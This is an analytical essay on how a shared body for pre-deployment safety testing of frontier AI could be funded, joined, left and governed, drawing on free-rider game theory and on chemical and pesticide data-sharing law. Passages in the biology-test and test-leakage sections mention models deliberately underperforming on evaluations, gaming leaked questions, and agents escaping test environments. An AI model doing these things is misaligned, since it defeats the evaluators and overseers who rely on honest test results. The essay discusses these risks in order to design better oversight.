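Random assignment worked in Gujarat because every auditor measured the same pollutants with the same methods. AI evaluators specialise much more. SecureBio tests for biological risks and Apollo Research for deception, so assigning either to test a model's hacking skills would waste time. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on safety evaluations of frontier models, including those at government institutes.

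Kalkar and colleagues address the worry about expertise by licensing evaluators for particular kinds of work and matching them to each job. If no single evaluator has all the skills, several can bid together, with one of them responsible for the result. This resolves most of the worry, but in a small field it also weakens the ban on choosing one's own evaluator. If only three organisations can run the biology tests, A can in effect choose one by documenting conflicts of interest at the other two.

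A could even create the conflict by hiring a strict evaluator for unrelated work. The fund could prevent this by barring its evaluators from taking any other work from developers, but it would then have to pay them enough to live on without that work, including in months when there is little testing to do. The shared-methods account could employ them to build new tests during those months, which would also help train more evaluators.

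Speed is the other practical difficulty. Leading developers release a new model about every two months on average, according to Kalkar and colleagues. The AI Safety Fund took about a year to get from its call for proposals to its second round of grants, though Meridian closed during that time. A committee that started looking for an evaluator only when each model was ready would delay every launch, and developers would soon demand to choose their own evaluators again.

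The committee could avoid this by assigning evaluators to developers before there is a model to test. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an evaluator of frontier AI certainly does. An evaluator might stay with developer A for two years and then move to B. By the second year it would know A's systems well but perhaps be too close to A's staff, so repeat tests by a different evaluator would be most useful then.

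## Declining to join and leaving

A committee can assign evaluators only to developers that have joined the arrangement and not left. If no law requires developers to take part, each can compare the cost of membership with what it would get anyway from testing that others pay for.

### The contribution game

Suppose four developers, A, B, C and D, each decide whether to put $10 million into shared tests. Every dollar one of them contributes is worth $0.40 to each of the four, perhaps because better tests reduce the chance of a disaster that would hurt the whole industry. A dollar is therefore worth $1.60 to the group, but the developer that contributes it gets back only $0.40, a net loss of $0.60.

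If all four developers pay, the body spends $40 million and each developer gains $16 million, or $6 million after subtracting its contribution. If D keeps its money, the body spends $30 million, which is worth $12 million to each developer. D is then $12 million better off, while the other three are only $2 million better off after paying. But A, B and C can make the same calculation, and if all four keep their money, none of them gains anything.

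In symbols, if developer i contributes gᵢ, the four together contribute G, and each dollar is worth m to each developer, then i's gain is

uᵢ = m × G − gᵢ

Free riding benefits the developer who does it whenever m is less than 1, but it leaves the group of n developers worse off whenever n × m is more than 1.

The game understates a developer's incentive to test, because it leaves out the private gains from testing one's own model. In *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026), Meta's Zuckerberg argues that users won't want agents that ignore their instructions and that companies are liable for the harm their systems cause. He says Meta delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking other labs to wait. If a dollar of testing brought Meta $0.70 from user trust and avoided lawsuits, on top of the common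 $0.40, Meta would spend it whatever its competitors did.

The private gain varies a lot between tests, though. Customers notice an agent that deletes the wrong files, but few will pay more for a model because it refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen. A court might hold the developer liable if the model did help, but only after the harm, and the damages could exceed what the company can pay. Writing a shared bank of test questions gives no developer an advantage over the others. Free riding is therefore most likely on common costs and on tests for harm to outsiders, and these make up much of what a joint body would pay for.

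In the game, every dollar is also interchangeable. In practice, A, B and C could test thoroughly and D could still release the model that causes the disaster. Refusing to take the tests is therefore usually worse than refusing to pay for them.

Finally, the game leaves out delay. An outsider can win customers while a member waits for its review, and the member's lost sales could far exceed the fee.

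### Who has stayed out

No AI arrangement has yet charged its members for a share of pre-deployment testing, so the companies that stayed out did so for other reasons.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta refused to sign it. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said it supported AI safety but that other requirements in the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and it called the copyright provisions an over-reach, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).

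Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that neither company had changed its position by 30 July 2026, three days before the European Commission gained the power to fine developers under the Act. The Commission listed 28 companies as full signatories in April 2026. By September the list had shrunk to 21, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which gives no reason for the change. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were still on it.

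In November 2026, six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere but not xAI, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). BetaKit reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign either. None of them appears to have explained why. The US Treasury secretary and the leaders of Britain and Japan attended the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), but their countries are not on the list of signatories.

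The signatories' promises include a common framework for evaluating advanced models and a public repository for results that aren't sensitive. Google and Meta promised nothing but will be able to read the repository. Google has signed the whole EU code and is helping to set up SAFA, so its absence from Paris is weak evidence of its attitude to testing. Cohere signed even though its chief executive has talked of a cartel, which fits his view that the dispute is over who writes the rules.

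Governments also change sides. At an earlier Paris summit, in February 2025, China signed a general statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain did not, according to ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI palpable*. The US vice-president, JD Vance, warned there against excessive regulation, and the British government cited the national interest, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit*. Britain thought the statement did too little about national security, according to ThePrint. The two governments had different objections, so no single concession would have brought in both.

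李 reports that SAFA's first round of assessments will probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models. They may fall below whatever threshold SAFA chooses, but Meta has also objected to the idea. Zuckerberg told Trump in August that he opposed a national body modelled on FINRA, according to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog in private call*. In an essay that month, he wrote that a policy delaying a model's release by even a month would add significant risk to America's lead over China.

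That is a little inconsistent with his pride in having delayed Muse for several months. Presumably he objects more to delays imposed by others than to those Meta chooses. He also wants more independent evaluators, and Meta signed the White House accord, under which each company hires its own auditor. To bring Meta in, SAFA would probably have to offer a fast review and let the company set its own release date, since a lower fee alone is unlikely to be enough.

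### Why voluntary groups stay small or shallow

In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett asked how many countries would sign an environmental treaty if nobody could force them to, and his answer also applies to AI developers. He called an agreement self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. After a member leaves, the others keep paying only if it is still worthwhile for them.

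In the game above, three developers that pay together each get back $1.20 for every dollar they put in, so they will carry on without a fourth. Two developers would get back only $0.80 each and would stop. D can therefore leave a group of four, knowing the others will continue, and gain $12 million instead of $6 million. If C then left too, the testing would end and C would lose its $2 million gain, so C stays. The only stable paying group has three members. In general, the stable group's size is the smallest whole number k for which k × m is greater than 1.

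| Value of each dollar to each developer | Developers that pay | Total gain | Total gain if all four paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | 4 | $8 million | $8 million |
| $0.40 | 3 | $18 million | $24 million |
| $0.60 | 2 | $28 million | $56 million |

The group shrinks as the tests become more valuable, because the remaining members have more reason to continue without anyone who leaves. All four pay only when cooperating gains them little. Barrett found the same pattern in treaties. A self-enforcing agreement could attract many signatories only when it achieved little more than they would have achieved separately.

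A body can also keep all its members by charging a lower fee. Suppose membership comes with a certificate worth $3 million to each developer, and the others would keep paying if one left. A developer that leaves saves a net 60 cents for every dollar of its fee but loses the certificate. With a $10 million fee, it saves $6 million and loses $3 million, so it leaves. With a $4 million fee, it saves only $2.4 million, so it stays. The lower fee keeps all four developers, but the body has $16 million to spend instead of $40 million.

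About 60 countries and organisations signed the more general of the two Paris declarations, the 2025 statement, while only six countries and ten companies had signed the more specific one, the Call, by 10 November 2026. This is weak evidence that more specific declarations attract fewer signatories, because the Call is recent and still open to new signatures.

Barrett's simplest model also assumes that the members are alike, but AI developers differ. If a dollar of shared testing were worth $1.10 to A, A would pay for all the tests itself, even if the others contributed nothing. The largest AI companies may be in a similar position, because they have the most to lose from a public backlash. The drawback is that A would then choose the tests.

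Developers also deal with each other year after year, so the others could threaten to stop testing if D left. But stopping would also hurt them and everyone who relied on the tests, so D might reasonably not believe the threat.

### Ways to hold a group together

#### Commitments that depend on others

Suppose each developer promises to pay $10 million only if all four sign. If D refuses, it gets nothing instead of $6 million, so it can no longer leave the cost to the others. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, used a looser condition. It took effect only once at least 11 parties, accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals concerned, had ratified it.

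The second half of that condition matters for AI because ten start-ups joining would not make up for Google's absence. A testing body could require signatures from the developers of, say, three quarters of the models above its threshold, but those developers would first have to agree on which models count.

Requiring all four signatures also gives every developer a veto, so a company that disliked joint testing could stop it by doing nothing. The condition may not be believable either, because A, B and C would each still gain $2 million by going ahead without D. D may therefore refuse and bet that they will drop the condition. They could make D's signature matter without giving D a veto by starting with the basic suite and building the cyber range only once a fourth member had joined.

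Anthropic took the opposite approach. Amodei announced that the company was committing to evaluator access "unilaterally", as quoted by ETV Bharat. An unconditional promise gets the work started and may embarrass competitors into doing the same, but it gives them no financial reason to, since they can benefit from whatever the evaluators learn whether or not they follow.

#### Benefits for members only

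Signing the EU code simplifies a company's dealings with the regulator. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission focuses on whether signatories are following the code. A company that hasn't signed must show by other means that it complies with the Act, for instance by comparing its own measures with those in the code. It may also get more requests for information and for access to its models. Signatories that needed time to put the code's measures in place could expect the Commission to assume good faith at first.

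A company that skips a chapter loses these advantages only for the matters that chapter covers. xAI can therefore use the code to show that it meets the safety obligations, but it has to show compliance on transparency and copyright another way. If xAI had been required to sign every chapter, it might not have signed at all. A testing body could also sell its services separately, so that a developer could join for the cyber range without accepting everything else. The risk is that each developer would pick only the tests it expected to pass.

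SAFA can't offer a regulator's attention in return for membership, but it could offer a certificate, use of its secure facilities, an earlier place in the testing queue and a vote on standards. In the game, these would have to be worth more to each member than $6 million a year plus any sales it loses because of the review. The certificate would be worth that much only if customers cared about it.

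Some benefits shouldn't be for members only. If SAFA discovered a technique that lets AI agents escape from a test environment, it would have to warn Meta too, since Meta's agents could do the same damage. Sharing urgent warnings with everyone removes one of the better reasons to join, but withholding them from non-members would defeat SAFA's purpose. Competition law also limits how far rivals may go in excluding another company.

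#### Market access, purchasing and insurance

The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that had not joined. Barrett later gave these restrictions much of the credit for the protocol's success. Once most buyers and sellers had joined, staying out meant losing a market, so each new member gave the remaining countries more reason to join. In the contribution game, new members instead increase the incentive to free ride.

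Hassabis's plan would use the American market in this way by making testing compulsory after a voluntary stage. A developer that expects the second stage has a good reason to join the first, while the tests are still changing and its engineers can influence them. But a developer that opposes compulsory testing has a reason to stay away, because the voluntary stage can prove less if fewer companies take part.

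Government purchasing is easier to change than market access, because an agency can often put a condition in its contracts without a new law on AI. The condition's effect depends on how much a developer sells to the government. If a contract would bring D $20 million in profit a year, a $10 million fee is worth paying. The condition would have little effect on a company that sells mainly to consumers or gives its model away.

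An insurer could refuse to cover an untested model or charge more to cover it. For a small developer whose business customers require it to carry insurance, this could be nearly as strong as a law. The largest developers can cover their own losses and could ignore this pressure. Insurance would then put the most pressure on the companies least able to afford the fee, so the body would still need to offer them a discount.

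### When a member leaves

An arrangement without a common budget is easy to leave. According to the European Commission's FAQ, a signatory of the EU code can withdraw at any time. Its withdrawal would not raise the other signatories' costs.

In a pooled fund, by contrast, one member's departure can raise the others' bills. Suppose B leaves the body in the A–D example and the cost of the tests stays the same. The basic suite now has three users instead of four, the cyber range has two instead of three, and A is the only user of the classified tests. Under the Shapley value, A's bill rises from $30 million to about $48.3 million: $13.3 million for the basic suite, $15 million for the cyber range and $20 million for the classified tests.

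| Developer | All four stay | B leaves | A and B leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 48.3 | – |
| B | 30 | – | – |
| C | 20 | 28.3 | 50 |
| D | 10 | 13.3 | 20 |
| Total ($ million) | 90 | 90 | 70 |

A would still pay less than if it tested alone, but it may decide that the audit required by the White House accord is enough. If A leaves too, the classified tests end because no remaining member needs them, and C's bill rises to two and a half times its original amount. C would then have a strong reason to leave as well.

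#### Notice and debts

A notice period gives the other members time to find a new member or cut the budget. With a year's notice, B would pay another $30 million before its departure raised their bills. Members could also commit two years ahead on a rolling basis. If B announced in January 2028 that it was leaving, it would still owe $60 million, its share for 2028 and 2029.

A departing member should have to keep testing its models, as well as paying, until its notice period ends. Otherwise B could resign the week before a test it expected to fail, pay what it owed, and release the model anyway. With a new model about every two months, a year's notice would cover about six releases.

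B may also still owe money after the notice period ends. Suppose the body signed a five-year contract for the classified facility at $20 million a year, when A and B were its only users. If B leaves after two years, $60 million remains to be paid, and B should owe at most half of that, $30 million. If the body can cancel the contract for $10 million, B's fair share is $5 million. An exit charge based on the actual loss is easier to defend than a fixed penalty, and it gives the body no reason to want a member to leave.

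Under the rules of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, a country that gives notice of withdrawal remains a member until the end of the following year and still owes its unpaid dues. The United States stopped paying in 2011 and left at the end of 2018. It agreed to pay its arrears of about $600 million only when it rejoined in 2023. The United States had owed the money throughout, but UNESCO had no way to collect it until the country wanted to come back. A private testing body could sue a company for unpaid dues under its membership contract, but the body's reserves might run out before the lawsuit ended.

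Strict terms also discourage developers from joining. A company that isn't sure what the tests will involve may accept a one-year commitment but refuse a five-year one. The body could let new members leave easily during their first year, then apply the longer terms before it spends heavily on their behalf.

The body would also need a rule for members that leave and rejoin. Without one, B could leave in a year with no major launch, save $30 million, and return just before it needed a certificate. Charging B for the common costs it had missed would remove most of the saving. The same charge would be harsh on a start-up that had been too small to join earlier, so the body should probably reserve it for former members.

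#### Pairing money with access

A developer can also withdraw in practice without formally leaving. It might keep paying its fee but send models late, or provide a version without the tools its customers will use. Or it might keep providing models but reduce its payments, much as Meta reduced its funding for its Oversight Board.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that companies currently grant access to their models at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. They propose that any agreement should pair a company's multi-year funding with access to its models, including internal ones it hasn't deployed, so that neither "can be quietly withdrawn".

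They don't say what should happen when a company stops paying its fee or providing its models. If the contract made access something the developer gives in return for the right to pay and belong, a developer that missed a payment could argue that it no longer had to provide models. The contract would have to make the two duties independent, so that failing to meet one didn't release B from the other. The body could suspend B's certificate as soon as either the fee or the models were overdue, and publish the reason. B's customers would then find out within weeks, and B would have to explain itself in public.

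Access to internal models is the harder promise to enforce, because the body can't ask for a model it doesn't know exists. Members would have to tell it about each new model when training ended or when their own staff began using it, and evaluators with employee-level access could check whether they had. Even then, a developer willing to accept the bad publicity and the exit charge could leave.

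## Opting out of a shared test with evidence of one's own

A developer may want to opt out of a shared test because it thinks the test measures the wrong thing, already has equally good evidence, or fears the test would expose its trade secrets. AI developers have no rules for this yet, but chemical companies have detailed ones because several companies often sell the same substance and regulators don't want each of them to repeat the same studies.

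### Separate data in the same registration

REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law, requires companies to register the substances they make or import in significant quantities with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and to supply data on their hazards. Companies registering the same substance must do so together, and one of them, the lead registrant, submits the safety studies for the whole group. Each company reports separately on matters such as how it uses the substance and people's exposure to it, according to a judgment of the EU's General Court on BAILII.

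Article 11(3) of the law, reproduced in reachonline.eu's *Registration of Substances*, lets a company submit some or all of the studies itself on any of three grounds:

- Submitting them jointly would be disproportionately costly.
- Joint submission would reveal information that the company considers commercially sensitive, and would probably cause it substantial commercial harm.
- The company disagrees with the lead registrant's choice of data.

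Article 19(2) gives the same right to companies that register intermediates, which are chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals. In either case, the company must send an explanation with its data. It may decide what is sensitive, but it must explain why disclosure would probably do it substantial harm.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/9* (2016) limits what a company gains by opting out. The company stays in the same registration as the others and must tell both ECHA and the earlier registrants that it is opting out. The right to opt out doesn't cover tests on vertebrate animals. If a company needs data from such a test and another company has already done it, the two must share the result, because the EU doesn't want more animals to suffer for the same information.

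Companies in a joint registration can't keep out a competitor that brings its own data. When a charcoal producer or importer wanted to rely entirely on its own studies, ECHA gave it access to the joint registration, and the lead registrant appealed. ECHA's *Board of Appeal decision on a joint submission dispute* reports that the lead registrant lost on this point. Once a company has told ECHA and the lead registrant that it is opting out, nobody can prevent its data from becoming part of the registration, though ECHA may later check whether the data are good enough.

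### Paying only for the data one needs

The 2016 regulation also sets out how companies that share data must divide the cost. Their agreement must list the cost of each study, the legal requirement it meets, and the cost of running the agreement. A company pays only for the information it needs for its own registration, and the same limit applies to administrative costs. This limit matters most to small producers, because the law requires fewer studies from companies that handle smaller quantities, as *Joint submission of data by multiple registrants* (2020) shows.

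Under the European default for chemicals, companies that can't agree on a formula each pay an equal share of the costs required for their own participation. When costs are itemised, this most naturally means that the companies that need a study split its cost equally. Splitting costs this way is also a shortcut for calculating the Shapley value, so the Shapley rule, which looked too elaborate for a voluntary body, is close to the European default.

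Agreements also have to provide for newcomers. Suppose three companies have each paid €100,000 for a €300,000 study and a fourth now needs it. With equal shares, the newcomer pays €75,000 and each of the others gets €25,000 back. The companies must keep yearly records of their costs, and of any money they receive from newcomers, for at least 12 years after the latest study.

The Commission wrote these rules because data-sharing had worked badly, especially for small companies. ECHA's *Report on the Operation of REACH and CLP 2016* (2016) found that administration made up about 30% of the total cost in the disputes ECHA saw in 2010, and more than 40% in those of 2013. Disputed cases are probably worse than average, but a newcomer quoted a single price can't tell how much of it pays for science. In September 2016 ECHA decided in a company's favour in a dispute over an unclear cost breakdown,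 an unjustified price rise and the lack of a refund arrangement.

### How companies have used the right

By 2016 ECHA had recorded 1,075 opt-outs, about one for every 50 dossiers it had received. Companies disagreed with the lead registrant's choice of data in 774 of these (72%), objected to the cost in 213 (20%) and wanted to protect confidential information in 88 (8%). An AI body might see a larger share of confidentiality claims, because some tests require a developer to hand over its most valuable product, while the formula of a common chemical is already public.

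Formal disputes were even rarer. Companies had brought 46 data-sharing disputes to ECHA, which accepted 44, or fewer than one for every hundred joint submissions. A third ended without a decision, mostly because the companies settled. ECHA decided about half of the others in favour of the company that complained, which then received permission to refer to the existing studies. The owners of those studies could claim compensation in a national court.

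ECHA was unsure how reassuring the low number of complaints was. Many agreements required disputes to go to private arbitration first, some of the 46 complaints came from groups of more than 70 companies, and ECHA's helpdesk received almost 1,000 questions about managing these groups before the 2013 deadline.

ECHA found that companies had broken the law by submitting 244 full registrations and 449 registrations of intermediates outside any joint registration. These companies had a short-term advantage over competitors that had paid towards the shared data, because they had paid nothing. Some of their own data were also poor. ECHA later changed its software to accept only one registration for each substance.

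Poor data have also been a problem among companies that left joint submissions to file on their own. In 2025 ECHA inspected 13 such dossiers, covering 11 substances, and almost all failed to meet the legal requirements, according to CIRS Group's *ECHA releases 2025 annual statistics on chemical evaluations*. These failures show that a company's confidence in its own data is weak evidence that the data are adequate, but they don't show how often opt-outs go wrong, because the sample is small and ECHA had singled these companies out for checks. CIRS Group's *ECHA releases five year operation report on REACH and CLP regulations* also lists opt-outs among the unsolved problems.

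### American pesticide law

Companies must register a pesticide with the EPA and supply safety data before selling it in the United States. The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) sets out when they can use a competitor's studies instead of doing their own. For ten years after the EPA first registers a new active ingredient, competitors need written permission to use the original studies. They can use other studies without permission, but must offer to pay if the studies were submitted within the past 15 years, according to govinfo's *Registration of pesticides*. After 15 years, anyone can use them free of charge.

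The competitor sends its offer to the company that submitted the study and gives the EPA proof of delivery. The companies then have 90 days to agree on a price or on a way of reaching one. If they fail, either can ask for an arbitrator. The arbitrator's decision is final, and courts can review it only for fraud, misrepresentation or other misconduct. The companies split the arbitrator's fee equally.

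Both sides have a strong reason to take part. A competitor that refuses to arbitrate or pay loses its registration and therefore the right to sell the product. If the owner of the study refuses, it loses its right to compensation, and the competitor can still use the study. The EPA gives either company only 15 days' notice before acting.

The EPA can also register the competitor's product while the two companies are still arguing about what the study was worth. This may be the law's most useful feature for AI developers that release a new model every two months.

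The EPA can also demand new studies of a pesticide already on the market. The pesticide's sellers then have 90 days to show that they are arranging the work, and they can agree to share it. If they haven't settled the terms 60 days after telling the EPA that they agreed to share, any of them can start arbitration. The EPA can suspend the registration of a seller that doesn't take part, and must restore it once the seller complies.

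### Exemption in return for payment

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the main American law on industrial chemicals, lets the EPA order every manufacturer of a chemical to test it. A manufacturer can then apply for an exemption if someone else is doing the testing. According to govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the EPA must grant the exemption if the applicant's chemical is equivalent to the one under test and another test would only duplicate the data. The applicant must reimburse whoever paid for the test, so this exemption, unlike the fee waivers for small companies described earlier, does not excuse a company from paying.

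Lexaris' *Procedures Governing Testing Consent Agreements and Test Rules* defines two chemicals as equivalent if one can stand in for the other in a test and regulators can use the data from one to make decisions about the other. If different forms of the chemical are on the market, the applicant may have to supply evidence such as its boiling point, impurities or manufacturing process. eCFR's *Exemptions From Test Rules* (1985) gives the applicant 15 days to clarify a claim that the EPA finds wrong or poorly supported.

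Each manufacturer has 30 days after the order takes effect to promise to run the test or apply for an exemption, and it is breaking the law from the 31st day if it has done neither. A company whose application fails can appeal, but it must still test during the appeal. If the company that promised the test doesn't start or finish on time, the EPA withdraws the exemption from everyone who was relying on it.

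The companies can agree on the payment themselves. If they can't, a hearing officer starts from the formula in eCFR's *Data Reimbursement* (1983), which divides the cost by production volume:

R = C × Vₓ / Vₜ

Here R is what company X owes, C is the total cost of the tests, Vₓ is the amount of the chemical that X produced or imported, and Vₜ is the total for all companies. A company with a fifth of the volume would owe $200,000 for a $1 million study. The officer can adjust this, for instance if the payment would badly damage X's competitive position or if X's product accounts for most human exposure. The duty to reimburse lasts five years after the EPA receives the data, or as long as the data took to produce, whichever is longer.

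### A possible rule for AI

No AI body has adopted an opt-out rule, so these suggestions are inferences from the three laws. Under REACH, a member may bring its own evidence but stays in the joint arrangement, which is the part of that law worth copying. TSCA offers a test of equivalence, and FIFRA offers a way to keep disputes about money from delaying a product.

#### Grounds

REACH's cost ground makes little sense for AI. A developer that can't afford the shared test needs a lower fee, because a cheaper test of its own could easily be a worse one. An AI body could instead accept these three grounds:

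- The shared test would expose trade secrets or model weights, and the developer can explain what harm would follow.
- The test doesn't work properly on this kind of model.
- The developer already has equivalent evidence about the same version of the model.

The claim that a test doesn't work is the easiest to abuse, since a developer is most likely to find fault with a test it expects to fail. The developer should therefore have to object before anyone runs the shared test on its model. Held-out questions would also make it harder for the developer to try the test privately first.

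#### Equivalence

Under TSCA's definition, the EPA compares two substances under the same test, so an AI body would have to adapt the definition to compare two tests of the same model. It would have to ask whether the developer's test could support the same decision about release as the shared test. A substitute biology test that covers only textbook knowledge fails this standard if the shared test also covers laboratory troubleshooting. A cyber test with a much lower token limit than the shared test's also fails, because UK AISI's results depended heavily on the limit.

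The body could check a substitute by running it on models that the shared test has already found dangerous. If the substitute misses a share p of dangerous models, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it catches all k of the models in the check is

(1 − p)ᵏ

A substitute test that misses one dangerous model in five would still catch all five dangerous models in a small check about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The body would need 14 dangerous models to bring that chance below 5%, and it is unlikely to have that many. It could add weaker models to see whether the substitute and the shared test rank them in the same order, but specialists would still have to examine the substitute's questions and methods.

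The fairest judge of equivalence is probably an evaluator that the body assigns and that has no contract with the developer and no part in running the substitute test. The developer shouldn't judge equivalence itself, and neither should its competitors, which might gain from a delay and would learn about its unreleased model from the application. The developer could appeal the decision through the body's ordinary procedure, but, as under TSCA, its duty to take the shared test would continue during the appeal.

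Under REACH, a company can opt out before ECHA checks its data. That would be too risky for a frontier model, especially one with downloadable weights, so the testing body should approve the company's substitute evidence before release.

#### The bill

Suppose A wants to skip the shared cyber range because it has one of its own. Under the Shapley value, A, B and C each pay $10 million for the shared range. A rule like REACH's would presumably charge A nothing for a test it doesn't use, so B and C would pay $15 million each. A would have a reason to build its own range if it could do so for less than $10 million. If it spent $9 million, it would save $1 million, but the three developers together would spend $39 million on ranges instead of $30 million.

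A should keep paying its $10 million share and save only the cost of its own test run. It should also pay for the equivalence review, which is needed only because A is opting out of the shared test. If A lets the other members use its range, the body could reduce A's fee by whatever this saves them.

A shouldn't have to keep paying for ranges it never uses, though. If it gives notice before the members commission the next range, B and C can decide whether they still want it at $15 million each. If A gives notice afterwards, it should pay its share.

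#### The deadline

The developer could be required to apply at least 60 days before the planned release, and the body could have 15 days to decide. That would leave 15 days to prepare whichever test the model has to take, followed by a 30-day review. For a release on 1 March 2027, the developer would have to apply by 31 December 2026 and would have its answer by 15 January. If the developer applied late, the model would have to take the shared test.

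Sixty days is as long as the usual gap between two models, so developers couldn't go through this process for every release. The body could approve a testing method for a year, or until the shared test changes, and then require only new results for each model. Fee disputes shouldn't delay a release. The developer could pay the disputed amount into a separate account and let an arbitrator divide it later.

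### A biology test that exposes the model's internals

Suppose the shared biology test has two parts. Evaluators first ask the model held-out questions about planning and repairing experiments. They then briefly retrain a copy of the model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, and ask again. They also examine its internal signals while it answers, to check whether it is deliberately doing badly. Developer B accepts the questions but refuses to hand over a copy, because the evaluators could learn how it built the model and someone could steal the weights.

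B's objection is about safety as well as money, because a stolen copy with its refusals removed would be as dangerous as anything the test is meant to prevent. But the objection applies only to the retraining and the internal signals, so B should take the first part of the test like everyone else. REACH likewise allows a company to opt out of some studies and share the others.

The body should then see whether it can run the same test somewhere B trusts more. Evaluators could work on B's premises with monitored laptops, one of the arrangements that Brundage and colleagues describe. If B agrees, it doesn't need to opt out. If B still refuses, it should have to say what the evaluators could learn in its own building, under its own supervision, that would cause it substantial harm.

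Suppose B has a good answer, for instance that even the format of the internal signals would reveal a new design. B's engineers could then do the retraining themselves while the assigned evaluator watches, chooses the questions and sees only the answers. The evaluator would no longer see the internal signals and would have to trust that the engineers had made a real effort.

The evaluator can test the skill of B's engineers by asking them to retrain a public model first. Suppose the evaluator's own staff have raised that model's score from 40% to 65%. If B's engineers reach only 50%, they aren't skilled enough or aren't trying. A good result still wouldn't prove that they tried equally hard on B's own model, so the body could set a stricter limit for the substitute test. If a score of 60% on the full test would require more safeguards before release, the limit for the substitute could be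 55%. If B's model scored 57% on the substitute, B could add the safeguards or take the full test.

B also sees the questions when they run on its servers, so the body has to replace them. With invented figures, B's bill might look like this:

| Item | Shared test | Substitute for the second part |
|---|---|---|
| Share of common costs | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Running the first part | $100,000 | $100,000 |
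| Running the second part, or watching B run it | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Equivalence review | – | $150,000 |
| Replacing exposed questions | – | $100,000 |
| Total | $2,200,000 | $2,450,000 |

The extra $250,000 would discourage a developer that merely wanted to save money, but not one that expected to fail, since a month's delay to a successful model could cost it far more. Only the equivalence review protects against the second kind of developer, and in this case that review means accepting some loss of evidence. If the specialists think only the internal signals can show whether the model is holding back, the body should refuse the substitute.

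### Where chemicals are a poor guide

A single toxicity study of ethanol can serve every producer because ethanol is the same substance from any factory, apart from its impurities. Chemical companies therefore share results. AI developers can mostly share only the tests and still have to run them on every model, because two models can differ in ways nobody knows about before testing, even if the same company built both.

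The closest AI equivalent to a common chemical is an open model that several cloud companies offer unchanged. If its developer has paid for a thorough evaluation, the cloud companies could rely on the result and contribute to its cost, much as companies do under TSCA. Each would still have to test its own filters, and its exemption should end as soon as it retrains the model.

A developer can sometimes also reuse part of another developer's result. After a laboratory trial with novices, a second developer might be able to use the results of the participants who worked without the model instead of recruiting another such group. The tasks and participants would have to be similar, and the information freely available to novices shouldn't have improved much since the first trial.

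Chemicals also stay the same after registration, but new information about their hazards or uses can make an update necessary. ECHA found that companies had never updated 64% of the registrations they had submitted since 2008. An AI developer can change its model every week, so if its opt-out didn't expire with each significant change, the evidence would soon describe a version no longer in use.

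AI tests also go out of date, so reimbursement periods of five or 15 years are much too long. Suppose A, B and C spend $12 million on a test that they expect to use for one year, and D joins after six months. Only $6 million worth of use is left, so D's fair share is a quarter of that, $1.5 million, and A, B and C should each get $500,000 back. If the body ignored the test's age, D would pay $3 million and the others would each get $1 million back.

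An AI body can't describe its tests to paying members as fully as REACH requires, because a developer could train its model on the questions, either deliberately or because they accidentally end up in the training data. The model could learn to fail or refuse those questions and still help with similar ones, so its score may change without the model becoming any less dangerous. Toxicity tests don't have this problem, because publishing one doesn't change the substance. The AI body could instead publish each question bank's cost and topics, and let an independent specialist confirm that the questions are worth the money.

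The questions in a developer's own test are even more likely to leak to the people who train the model, since the people who wrote them may work in the same office. An outsider should write at least some of the questions in a test that replaces the shared one and keep them secret until the test begins.

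## Votes, objections and appeals

A developer that pays its share and takes the shared test may still think that the budget is too large, a test measures the wrong thing, the evaluator has misjudged its model, or the published report would give away secrets. The same voting rule shouldn't be used for all four disputes. For example, A's large contribution gives it a reasonable claim to influence the budget, but A shouldn't help decide whether D's model is dangerous, because A would gain customers if D had to delay its release.

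No AI testing body has published rules for all of these disputes. Practice in other industries, and some proposals for AI, suggest dividing them up roughly like this:

| Subject | Who decides | What a member can do if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | The members, with votes that partly reflect what they pay | Vote against it, or give notice and leave |
| Test method | A technical committee on which no single interest dominates | Object in writing, then appeal if the committee ignored its own procedure |
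| Finding on one model | The assigned evaluator | Ask for a second opinion from other evaluators |
| Publication | The evaluator, apart from narrow redactions | Ask an arbitrator to rule on a redaction |

### Votes by contribution

If A, B, C and D get one vote for every million dollars they pay under the Shapley value, they have 30, 30, 20 and 10 votes, or 90 in total.

A simple majority needs more than 45 votes, which any two of A, B and C can reach. D can never change the outcome, because the largest losing total without it is 30, and its 10 votes would raise that only to 40. C has as much influence as A, although it pays a third less.

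If a decision needs at least two thirds, or 60 votes, A and B can pass it together. When they disagree, whichever of them has C's support has 50 votes and also needs D's 10, so D sometimes decides the outcome. If a decision needs three quarters, or 67.5 votes, A and B have only 60 and need either C or D. B, C and D also have only 60 together, so A can block any decision, and so can B.

If the rule requires "more than" two thirds instead of "at least" two thirds, 60 votes are no longer enough, and A and B gain vetoes at that threshold too.

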